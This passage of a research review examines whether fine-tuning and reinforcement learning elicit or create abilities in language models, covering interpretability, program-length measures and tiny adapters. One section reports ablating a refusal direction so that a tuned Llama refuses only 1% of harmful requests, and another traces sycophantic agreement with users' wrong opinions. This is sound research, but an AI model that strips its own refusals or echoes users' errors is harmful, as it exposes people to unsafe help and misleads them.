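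Reinforcement learning seems to extend what a model can do mostly on tasks that earlier training covered thinly, such as invented languages, unusual puzzles and formal specifications. Most of the evidence that the base model sets a fixed limit comes from school and competition mathematics, which current base models have already trained on heavily.

### Reasoning from a base model with unchanged weights

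If reinforcement learning mainly makes good reasoning more probable, other ways of doing that should produce similar gains. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du changed only how a base model chooses its answers. Their method favours complete answers that the model gives a high probability. For example, if one answer is twice as probable as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it sixteen times as probable as the other. Because there are too many possible answers to list, the software repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and tends to keep the more probable version.

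This sampling method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and sometimes beat it on other tasks, without a grader or any training examples. Its answers also stayed more varied than reinforcement learning's, though each one took much more computing. Because the method can't give the model a fact or technique it lacks, the results are among the best evidence that ordinary sampling understates what a base model can do.

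Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They identified patterns of internal activity associated with particular reasoning steps, such as checking a result, and added them to a base model's activity at moments determined by a trained reasoning model. Although they intervened at only a small share of the tokens, the base model recovered most of the reasoning model's advantage on mathematics tests. This shows that the base model can carry out the steps but leaves open whether it could have organised them, and choosing when to use each step may be a large part of reasoning well.

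Both experiments used recent base models whose training data may have included many worked solutions and even the test problems. Leaked test problems can distort the results of reinforcement learning studies in particular, because the training may only make a model more likely to produce an answer it had already memorised. Some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random, which suggests that the training brings out something they already had.

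Ettinger and colleagues designed the Olmo 3 RL-Zero runs to avoid this problem. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model, whose training data are public, and removed overlaps between those data and the problems they used. As a further check, they tried random rewards and found that mathematics scores improved only with correct rewards. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from leaked answers. They could still reflect reasoning the model learned earlier, since its mid-training data included billions of tokens of worked reasoning from other models.

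### What reinforcement learning changes after instruction tuning

Most developers apply reinforcement learning after instruction tuning, which makes it harder to tell what each stage contributes. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (November 2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai separated the effects of the two stages in OLMo-2-1B. They instruction-tuned the base model on different versions of the GSM8K solutions, some with deliberate errors, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each resulting model. They also tried tuning on a handful of three-line examples that only add two numbers. The scores below count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right.

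| Instruction tuning data | After instruction tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K solutions, all with errors (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight correct sums | – | 60.9% |
| Eight incorrect sums | – | 69.3% |

Reinforcement learning brought the model to about the same score whether the solutions it had copied were right or wrong. Misra and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches the form of an answer and that the model discovers the reasoning through reinforcement learning. The claim about instruction tuning is well supported. Eight wrong sums can't teach a model arithmetic, but they can teach it to show its working and put the answer after four hash symbols, where the marking program reads it. The eight-point difference between training on correct and incorrect sums is probably variation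 between runs, since there is no obvious reason why wrong sums should help.

The evidence does not establish that reinforcement learning added the reasoning ability. The ability did not come from instruction tuning, but it could already have been in the base model. With 32 attempts, the model that had skipped instruction tuning solved 80.1 percent of the problems, and the instruction-tuned models were less than 10 points ahead. So even learning the form first largely improved reliability. The evidence also comes from versions of a single small model tested on school mathematics.

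Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, studied a much larger model in the same month. They used reinforcement learning to train five separate adapters, each on one kind of task, and left the model's own 120 billion weights unchanged. Gains on 12 tests ranged from 4.5 points on IFBench to 13.8 on questions about professional documents, where the score rose from 10.4 to 24.2 percent. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, the score rose from 86.9 to 92.1 percent. Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which made the training tasks and built 4 of the 12 tests.

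Mehta and Chen call their starting point the base model, but it appears to be NVIDIA's released version, which had already been through post-training, so their results show what further training adds to a finished assistant. In most of the failures they examined, the starting model had acted before it knew what the task required. On office tasks, it never opened the email inbox or chat in 74 percent of cases, though these often held the rules it needed. After training, this fell to 41 percent, and the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 14.8 to 27.5 percent.

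Opening an inbox is not a new ability for such a model. The chart adapter's results are even clearer evidence that the training changed habits. With software tools, the adapter raised the score on one chart-reading test from 39.4 to 50.6 percent, mainly because the model more often wrote code to measure the marks on a chart. Without tools, the score rose by only 0.2 points, so the model had not become noticeably better at reading charts unaided. The habit of looking things up also carried over to new settings, since the adapter trained only on documents raised the score on the office tasks by 8 points.

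### Longer answers

Careful habits make a model's output longer. On the 11 tests with suitable records, Mehta and Chen's trained models wrote between 1.23 and 2.07 times as many tokens per attempt as the starting model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has argued that much of the recent gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer outputs. On his view, the training improves a model largely by letting it use more computing on each problem, which a developer has to pay for every time someone uses the model.

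Pass@k counts attempts regardless of their length. If a trained model writes twice as many tokens per attempt as the base model, the base model should get twice as many attempts so that both use the same total number of tokens. Yue and colleagues set the same maximum length for both models in a comparison, usually 16,384 tokens, but the models can still write very different amounts under that cap. Where training lengthens the answers, the base model would catch up sooner in a comparison at equal total tokens than it does in the published curves.

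Length alone does not improve an answer, however. The base model that named a president and then listed the governor of Florida and the rights of plant breeders also wrote a long answer. A model gains from additional tokens only if it uses them to try another method or check its work. The chart adapter's longer attempts helped because they contained measurements. As Ord argues, much of the improvement comes from extra computation, but a model still has to learn when more work is worthwhile.

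## What changes inside the network

Test scores can't always show whether tuning strengthened an ability or created it, so researchers also compare the inside of the network before and after tuning. They can do this when a developer has released the weights of both the base model and the tuned model.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last layer's hidden states.

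The simplest way to compare the two models is to subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's. This shows where tuning changed the network but not what the changes do, because the size of a change is not a reliable guide to its effect on the model's answers. Researchers also run the same text through both models and compare the hidden states layer by layer.

Researchers test cause and effect with activation patching. They copy part of the computation from one run into another and check whether the answer changes. Jang and colleagues used this method to show that their model had stored capitals it failed to produce. Researchers can also copy from a base model into its tuned version. If the tuned model can use what the base model computed, the two probably represent that information in a similar way.

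### A thin layer over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues worked with models small enough for the researchers to know which abilities each had. In one experiment, they pre-trained a small network on several tasks, including counting how often a letter occurs in a string. They then tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the tuning sets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one.

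When b had made up only 0.1 percent of the counting tasks in pre-training, the model took this shortcut and did badly on strings where the shortcut didn't work. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's but lowered its score on the new task. A simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the tuned model's hidden states. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a wrapper because it changes how the model uses an old ability without removing that ability.

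The few-neuron result came from tuning with a learning rate one hundredth of the pre-training average. At one tenth of that average, tuning could alter the underlying computation when the data contained no shortcut. The thirtyfold reduction that Lambert gives for OLMo 2 lies between these two rates. The task also made a wrapper likely, because adding one is a very small change. When b had been more common in pre-training and the shortcut sometimes failed, the model learned to count b's properly. It had been poor at this before, so the researchers conclude that it learned the skill from tuning.

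They also tested models trained on short, simple stories, some with a plot twist. One method of tuning reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12 percent. Retraining the model to write twists raised the share to 56 percent after 30 updates. A control model whose pre-training had included no twists also started at 12 percent but reached only 31, so tuning had suppressed the ability without erasing it. After 3,000 updates, however, the control had overtaken the first model, 81 percent to 75.

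Developers who tune a safe model for an unrelated purpose could therefore accidentally remove a wrapper that kept it safe. The result is more limited as evidence about elicitation, because a model can keep all its old abilities and still gain new ones.

### The same circuit with more heads

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for a shared mechanism in full-sized language models. Their prompts described seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q") and ended with "Box F contains the", so the right next word was "apple". In Llama 7B, they found a circuit, or set of components, of 72 attention heads that did this task as well as the whole model. They then tested the same 72 heads in three tuned versions, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

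| Model | Tuning data | Whole model | Original 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, through an adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets with as many heads as the circuit scored almost zero. Copying the circuit's activations from the tuned models into Llama improved Llama's answers, so the models' internal representations were compatible. Since the arithmetic data contained no boxes, it couldn't have taught the task directly. Prakash and colleagues conclude that tuning enhances an existing mechanism.

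The researchers' own figures suggest that tuning improved the original circuit and also brought in heads that had not noticeably contributed before. In Goat, the original heads reach 89 percent of the full model's accuracy, but most of that accuracy was there before tuning. They account for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the arithmetic-tuned models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones.

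### Attention to the instruction

To see how tuning affects the use of instructions, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared LLaMA with Vicuna and Mistral with its instruction-tuned version. For each word $x_n$ in the prompt and each word $y_m$ in the response, they estimated how much the response word's probability would fall without the prompt word:

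$$I_{n,m} = P(y_m \mid \text{context}) - P(y_m \mid \text{context without } x_n)$$

They then scored each prompt word by how widely its influence spread over the response. By their formula, a word that influences four response words equally scores 2.8 times as much as a word that influences only one. On LIMA's test prompts, the instruction words averaged 1.56 in Vicuna and 1.27 in LLaMA. The gap was smaller on two other sets of prompts, where Vicuna averaged 1.13 against LLaMA's 0.94 on one and 1.34 against 1.18 on the other.

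The score may reflect a model's success at following instructions more than it explains that success. Vicuna's score on LIMA prompts averaged 1.62 when its answer followed the instruction and 1.28 when it didn't, and the lower figure is almost the same as LLaMA's overall average. The researchers scored each model on its own answers, and LLaMA's often strayed from the task. The instruction has less influence on the words of such an answer, whatever caused it to stray.

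Wu, Yao and colleagues also found changes in the weights. After tuning, more of the word pairs that attention heads respond to included verbs common in instructions, especially in the lower and middle layers. In the feed-forward networks, a larger share of the patterns concerned tasks such as writing, coding and mathematics, while the balance between grammar, meaning and other levels of language stayed the same.

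Even before tuning, instructions affect how the model processes text. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) reports that adding an instruction to a sentence changes LLaMA's attention well beyond the normal variation. This effect fades in LLaMA's deeper layers, near the output, but grows there in the tuned Vicuna and Alpaca. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports a related shift in Llama models. In the base versions, the attention heads that carry a written instruction are several layers deeper than those that carry solved examples. Post-training brings the instruction heads to almost the same depth as the example heads, which remain unchanged.

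Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, tested whether the internal trace of an instruction is enough to direct a model. They gave OLMo 2 models an instruction such as "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color", followed by an animal. They then copied the hidden state from the end of the instruction into a run that contained only the animal. The right answer ranked higher as a result, with the largest gain when they copied from two layers at once. The base model formed these traces too, but the researchers conclude that only tuning enables the trace to select which later computations the model uses. If so, the base model already represents the instruction and can perform the computations needed to answer it, and tuning connects the two.

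Like the pianist who needs only a few lessons on the organ's pedals, this case is hard to classify as elicitation or acquisition.

### Facts, truthfulness and refusal

Factual knowledge changes least. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, instruction-tuned and fully post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked each model whether statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" were true. Then they replaced the hidden state at one position with the corresponding one from a matching true statement about Paris, and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". Repeating this for every layer and token showed where the model processes the fact.

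For Llama, the maps before and after tuning had correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements, one of them drawn from the tuning data. The method tends to produce high correlations because it sets every value in the lower half of the range to zero, and large areas of matching zeros make two maps look alike. On some sets, the maps differed by half of the scale at one location. But the same few positions stood out in both models.

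Two models can store facts in the same place but in different forms, so Du and colleagues copied hidden states between the base and tuned models to check. Copying from the base model into a tuned one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. The tuned models could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, and they also had new ones that the base model couldn't use.

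The base model's internal signal for truth still worked well after post-training. This signal was calculated as the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. A classifier built from that difference in the base model labelled the post-trained Llama's hidden states for statements about cities with 95.9 percent accuracy, compared with 94.7 percent for one built from the post-trained model itself.

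The refusal signal did not transfer. The researchers computed a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, then removed it from the post-trained Llama's hidden states on harmful requests and added it on harmless ones.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
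| Post-trained model | 1% | 100% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model already refused 21 percent of the harmful requests without intervention, and adding its own refusal direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 59 percent. Post-training seems to have given the model a new mechanism for a behaviour it already showed occasionally, so a behaviour present both before and after tuning may depend on different mechanisms.

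### Which layers tuning changes

If instruction tuning changed only the format of answers, we might expect its effects mainly near the output, where the model selects its next word. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the changes in Mistral 7B and in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose models with a released version that had gone through instruction tuning but no later training stage.

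Researchers compared hidden states using a similarity score that equals 1 when two models arrange the same texts in the same pattern. In the 32B model, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. They also tuned the models on another dataset and measured how much each layer's attention weights changed. In the 13B model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and more than 0.10 in the last.

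These findings fit the idea that tuning mostly adjusts the output, but the layers that change most need not be the ones where training helps most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues trained adapters of about the same total size in different parts of the network and got the best results from those in the middle. On GSM8K, the 7B model scored 37.5 percent with an adapter in one inner fifth of its layers and 28 percent with an adapter across all layers. The 1B model scored 13.5 percent with an adapter in only the last fifth and 19 percent with one across all layers.

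This counts against the version of "format only" in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, which allows changes only to the final output layer. It is weaker evidence against the broader hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, because even the format of a response may have to be determined in the middle layers. Changes to those layers also affect everything the later layers compute.

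These scores should be treated with caution because the set-up probably didn't bring out the models' full ability. The best 32B result on GSM8K was 32 percent, about half of what Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted curve gives for Llama 3 8B after 7,500 examples. In another experiment, the researchers swapped a fifth of the layers at a time between the base and tuned 13B models. The MMLU score changed by at most 0.3 points, which is too little to show which layers matter. The small change does suggest that tuning had altered little of what MMLU measures.

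### A stronger response to the user's opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (September 2026), Chen, Ying and colleagues studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without the opinion, and copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it. A score of 0 means the copy had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the model's original preference.

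Some attention heads in the first half of the network, called opinion heads, carry the user's view, and others in the second half, called answer heads, retrieve the answer. Copying the outputs of only four opinion heads reduced how often the model adopted the user's view, from 100 to 13.5 percent of questions.

The researchers then repeated the test on the base model. Nine of the ten strongest answer heads were the same in both models, and their average effects were almost identical, at 0.118 and 0.117. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were also the same, but the tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

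The doubling may overstate the change, because heads chosen for being strongest in the tuned model will tend to look weaker in any other model. A line fitted through all the early heads rises by 1.33 for each unit of effect in the base model, which suggests a smaller increase. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had also been through preference training, which may reward agreement with the user, so instruction tuning may not be the cause. The comparison covers only questions on which both models gave in, so it doesn't show how much more often the tuned model gives in.

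Still, strengthening an existing mechanism can reverse an answer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the base model's knowledge favours the right answer by 2 units and the user's opinion favours the wrong one by 1.2. The model answers correctly. If tuning doubles the effect of the opinion to 2.4, the model answers incorrectly, even though tuning added no new mechanism and removed no knowledge.

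Inspecting the base model's heads could have revealed the tendency before tuning, which is a good reason to count this as elicitation. But the base model's answers to the question showed no sign of it, so it is also reasonable to say that the model acquired a bad habit. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on whether "already had" refers to the mechanism or to the behaviour.

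Tuning can also make a model rely less on certain attention heads. When Ren and Wang switched off the heads that look back to earlier occurrences of a word, the benefit of repetition fell sharply in base models but not in tuned ones.

### Information that a model holds but may not use

Finding the right information in a base model's hidden states is weaker evidence of an ability than patching, as an experiment on software tools illustrates. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's hidden states over a few requests for each tool, such as a weather service or a calendar. They then predicted which tool a new request needed by finding the average closest to its hidden states. This worked in base versions of Gemma and Llama that wrote the actual tool calls poorly. Supplying the opening of the call, to test whether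 the layout was the only obstacle, did not fix Gemma's calls. In the middle layers, averages taken from a base model also kept most of their accuracy when applied to its tuned version.

A separate program given only the text of the request predicted the tool about as well as could be done from the base models' hidden states. Those states may contain only the information that the request was about the weather, which any model that understands the sentence would have. They are therefore not clear evidence that the base models chose the right tool and merely failed to write the call.

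A stricter test is to change the hidden state and see whether the tool call changes. In eight tuned models, adding the difference between two tools' average hidden states switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 percent of cases. The method generally worked better in tuned models than in base models, though at 27 billion parameters the base models sometimes matched their tuned versions. As with the traces of instructions in OLMo 2, tuning seems to have strengthened the effect of information already present in the base model on the model's output.

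## How many bits of information tuning adds

Researchers usually measure a prompt in tokens, a tuning set in examples and an adapter in weights, which makes the three hard to compare. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use bits for all three by asking how long a program must be to make a given model reach a given score. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a short program should be enough to get high scores from a base model.

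### Task complexity

In this framework, a task $T$ consists of a set of possible inputs, a probability $p$ for each, and a rule $S$ that scores any answer. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program $P$ takes in a problem $x$ and returns an answer $P(x)$. Its score is the average over all problems:

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[S(x, P(x))]$$

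The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

This program has to be self-contained. To solve word problems, it would need everything required to read English and plan a calculation, so it would presumably be very long. A second definition gives the program free use of a model's weights $\theta$:

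$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the information the model contains about the task. A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$.

Suppose a self-contained program needs ten billion bits to solve 90 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, and a program that can use a certain model needs only 5,000 (both bit counts are invented). The model is then (5,000, 90%)-adaptable to school mathematics, and it contains almost all of the ten billion bits.

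The superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that a pre-trained model is adaptable, with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$, to many tasks that are complex without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose cutoffs for $b$ and $\delta$, so they leave both unspecified and plot the best score they found at each length.

Task complexity generalises Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No procedure can compute either in general. But any working program gives an upper limit on the shortest length, so the researchers built many programs and measured their lengths.

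### Programs that store examples, weights or a prompt

| What the program stores | What it does when it runs | Length of the stored part |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed training examples | Restores the examples, tunes the model on them, then answers the test questions | The model's loss on the examples, in bits |
| Adapter weights | Adds the adapter to the model, then answers | 16 bits per weight, or fewer with a method that learns how precisely to store them |
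| A compressed prompt | Restores the prompt, puts it before each question, then answers | The model's loss on the prompt, in bits |

The length also includes the Python script that does this work.

The compression uses the model's own predictions, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. The full mathematics training set of 395,000 examples compressed to about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, or about 76 bits per example, which is the size of nine or ten letters of ordinary text.

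The researchers used SmolLM3 3B, an open model from Hugging Face, and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, mostly from the end of main pre-training. They tested the models on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval. Prompts mostly gave the best scores among the shortest programs, compressed examples in the middle range, and adapters among the longest.

### School mathematics from 545 bytes

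Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. On IFEval, each model needed much more, slightly over $10^7$ bits (1.25 megabytes), to reach its best score.

The shortest programs are probably mostly code. The script for the prompt methods takes 3,704 bits, and even the script that runs the model with no examples takes 2,952. If the 4,358-bit program contains a prompt, as most programs of that length did, the prompt accounts for only 654 bits. The result would then mostly restate, in bits, how much a few solved examples help a base model.

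Raising Olmo 3 32B's score from 72.2 to 78.4 percent took a program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2 percent. Even the longest programs did not substantially improve on 78.4 percent.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this curve to respond to Lambert and to Raghavendra and colleagues, who had objected that scores keep rising well beyond the first examples. They read the hypothesis as a prediction that scores will level off quickly. When the definition includes the target score, a short program can reach 72 percent even if reaching 95 percent would take a very long one.

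The reply removes the apparent contradiction but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Because the hypothesis sets no limit on length and no minimum score, a steep curve and a gradual one could both support it. Someone who cares most about the last 20 points can accept all of these measurements and still believe that tuning teaches the model something important.

### Random, pre-trained and post-trained weights

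To see what each training stage contributes, the researchers repeated the measurements with different checkpoints. With random weights, the best program they found for Olmo 3 7B reached 1.1 percent on GSM8K and 26.6 percent on IFEval, where even nonsense text can satisfy an instruction such as avoiding commas. With pre-trained weights, the best scores were 67.6 percent on GSM8K and 68.5 percent on IFEval.

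Reaching those scores took $5 \times 10^6$ bits (625 kilobytes) for GSM8K and $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits (about 3 megabytes) for IFEval. Before post-training, SmolLM3 improved on GSM8K until the program was 6.2 gigabytes long, enough to store a new value for every weight. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval.

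Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes high scores reachable and post-training makes them easy to reach. They see this as a precise version of the claim that post-training brings out what a model has already learned. But the program needed to reach a high score would also become shorter if post-training had taught the model something new. If a model learned Latin only in post-training, a program that used its post-trained weights to translate Latin would still be short, because the weights don't count toward the program's length. The lengths measured with pre-trained weights are therefore better evidence of what the base model had already learned.

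Those lengths can be far from the true minimum. The 6.2-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 scored 58.4 percent, but a program of nearly the same length could store the released post-trained weights and score 82.8 percent. The lower score therefore reflects the training data and methods that the researchers tried.

The difference between each model's two checkpoints also includes the effect of mid-training, which came after the pre-trained checkpoint and added 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data of both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. They added translation and e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, to help separate this overlap from the general effect of post-training.

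### What program length leaves out

All the published lengths are upper limits. Ordinary file compression would have shrunk the full sets of weights by about a fifth, but the researchers left it out because it was slow. They also tried combining compressed examples with a small number of trained weights, but this did not clearly improve on their other programs. Their curves may already be close to the best possible, or that combination may not work well.

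Nobody has a good way to find the shortest self-contained program for school mathematics, so the researchers could not measure how much information a model contains about a task. They had to assume that their tasks are complex without a model, which is plausible but untested.

Software libraries count as part of the computer, so the code that runs and trains a neural network doesn't count toward a program's length. In theory, changing the computer or programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily exceed 4,358 bits. The exact length of the shortest programs therefore means little, though comparisons between programs that differ by millions of bits are still informative.

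The length of a program also doesn't include the work of finding it. A small adapter may have been trained on 395,000 examples, but only its weights count toward the length. For IFEval, the researchers had a post-trained Olmo 3 32B model write ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts and kept the correct ones as training data. Someone who wanted to bring out the same ability would have to do the same or similar work, so a short program doesn't necessarily mean that an ability is easy to bring out.

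### One bit per weight

In an earlier measurement, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (*BitDelta*, 2024) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version and tried to compress the difference. They expected it to compress well because tuning uses much less compute than pre-training.

For each weight, they kept only whether tuning had raised or lowered it, which takes one bit. They then gave all the changes in a weight matrix the same size:

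$$\hat{\Delta} = \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\alpha$ starts as the average size of the changes. If tuning changed three weights by +0.003, −0.001 and +0.002, the compressed version changes them by +0.002, −0.002 and +0.002. A short calibration on ordinary web text then adjusts $\alpha$ to bring the compressed model's outputs closer to the tuned model's.

Llama 2 7B scored 13.6 percent on GSM8K, its chat version scored 22.7 percent, and the compressed chat version scored 20.2 percent. On MT-Bench, the original chat version scored 6.56 out of 10 and the compressed version scored 6.47. The exact size of each change therefore matters little.

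One bit per weight still comes to nearly a gigabyte for a model of this size. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a tuning set can be much smaller. SmolLM3 has about $3 \times 10^9$ weights, while their mathematics training set compresses to $3 \times 10^7$ bits, and anyone with the base model and the same training script could use that set to recreate the tuned model. (They write that the one-bit result understates the information that tuning adds, but by their own figures it overstates it a hundredfold.)

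Compression methods that use the same space can preserve very different amounts of what tuning did. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 128 strongest patterns in each matrix of changes, the GSM8K score fell to 11.8 percent, lower than the base model's. For a typical matrix in this model, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, storing those patterns at 16 bits per number takes exactly as much space as storing one bit per weight.

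### Changing only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defines a superficial change by where in the model it happens instead of how many bits it takes to describe. The researchers trained only the last layer of Llama 2 base models to imitate the chat versions' next-token probabilities. On average, this recovered 58 percent of the chat models' gain over the base models in school mathematics and 78 percent of their gain on TruthfulQA. The researchers concluded that the rest of the gain, especially in reasoning, is not superficial.

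In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry. The model with the new output layer worked through the problem step by step, as the chat model did, and correctly calculated the three costs as $204, $160 and $330, but it gave the total as $894 instead of $694. The researchers attribute the error to the fact that the output layer cannot combine information from different tokens. This explanation is reasonable, but a single wrong digit could have other causes.

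Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who reject this definition of "superficial", applied the method to Olmo 3 7B and found that it produced neither short programs nor high scores. The output layer is also large. In Llama 2 7B it has about 131 million weights, which take up about two billion bits at 16 bits each.

However, short programs did badly on the older Llama 2 models. On school mathematics, the 7B model scored 4.9 percent with the URIAL prompt, 5.8 percent after tuning on LIMA's examples, and 14.0 percent with the new output layer. The prompt and the examples were meant for general conversation, so a prompt with solved problems might have done better. The newer models may also respond more strongly to a short prompt because their pre-training included more mathematics.

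The two findings are compatible. Better reasoning may require changes in how a model processes a problem well before the output layer, and a short prompt can cause such changes without altering any weights. The disagreement is mainly about whether "superficial" should describe where a change occurs or how much information is needed to produce it.

### Thirteen trained numbers

The smallest adapters come from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds a change $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix $W$:

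$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,R\,V^\top, \qquad R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest patterns already present in $W$, usually the top two. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which many or all of the network's weight matrices can share. With $u = 13$ and 16 bits per number, the trained part of the adapter takes up 208 bits.

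Reinforcement learning that changed only 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent. Instruction tuning with the same number of parameters reached only 83 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning pushes a model to store every detail of its example answers, even those that don't matter for solving the problem. In reinforcement learning, the only new information is whether each answer was right, which is at most one bit per answer.

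They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six mathematics tests.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

The first and last rows are another group's published results. The untrained model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K here but 76 percent in the first experiment, so the set-up alone can shift the score by 12 points. Much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore come from the model adjusting to the set-up. The gains on the harder tests are better evidence, and training just 13 numbers gives about two thirds of the average improvement from training all the weights.

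Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. They caution that their results cover only mathematics, and that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers to match Qwen's performance. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so these experiments don't show what a base model could do with such a small change.

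*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully tuned one. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families. They replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries different values for the trained numbers and counts how many practice problems the model solves with each. With up to four trained numbers, the search matched or beat reinforcement learning overall. When they scored each model on its single most probable answer, the search needed about 2,000 practice answers on average to overtake reinforcement learning's final result for the larger models, compared with 101,000 for reinforcement learning.

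The search never shows the model a solution. The search receives at most one bit per practice answer, about 2,000 bits in total, and uses them to choose up to four numbers. This is hard to explain unless the base model was already close to solving many of the problems.

### Whether few bits means little was learned

A small number of bits does limit how many facts they can hold. Suppose a program has to supply the capitals of invented countries, and each capital is equally likely to be any of 1,024 names. Each fact then takes 10 bits. The 654 bits that may make up the prompt in the 4,358-bit program could hold 65 such facts, and TinyLoRA's 208 bits could hold 20. Neither could have given a model a large number of mathematical facts.

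Skills have no such limit. The prompt "Answer in French" is short because it points to an ability the model already has. The prompt "$a \star b$ means $2a + 3b$" is about as short, but it states a rule invented for this example. A model given this prompt could work out $4 \star 5$, which it could otherwise only guess. Program length therefore does not distinguish a prompt that points to an existing ability from one that gives the model a new rule.

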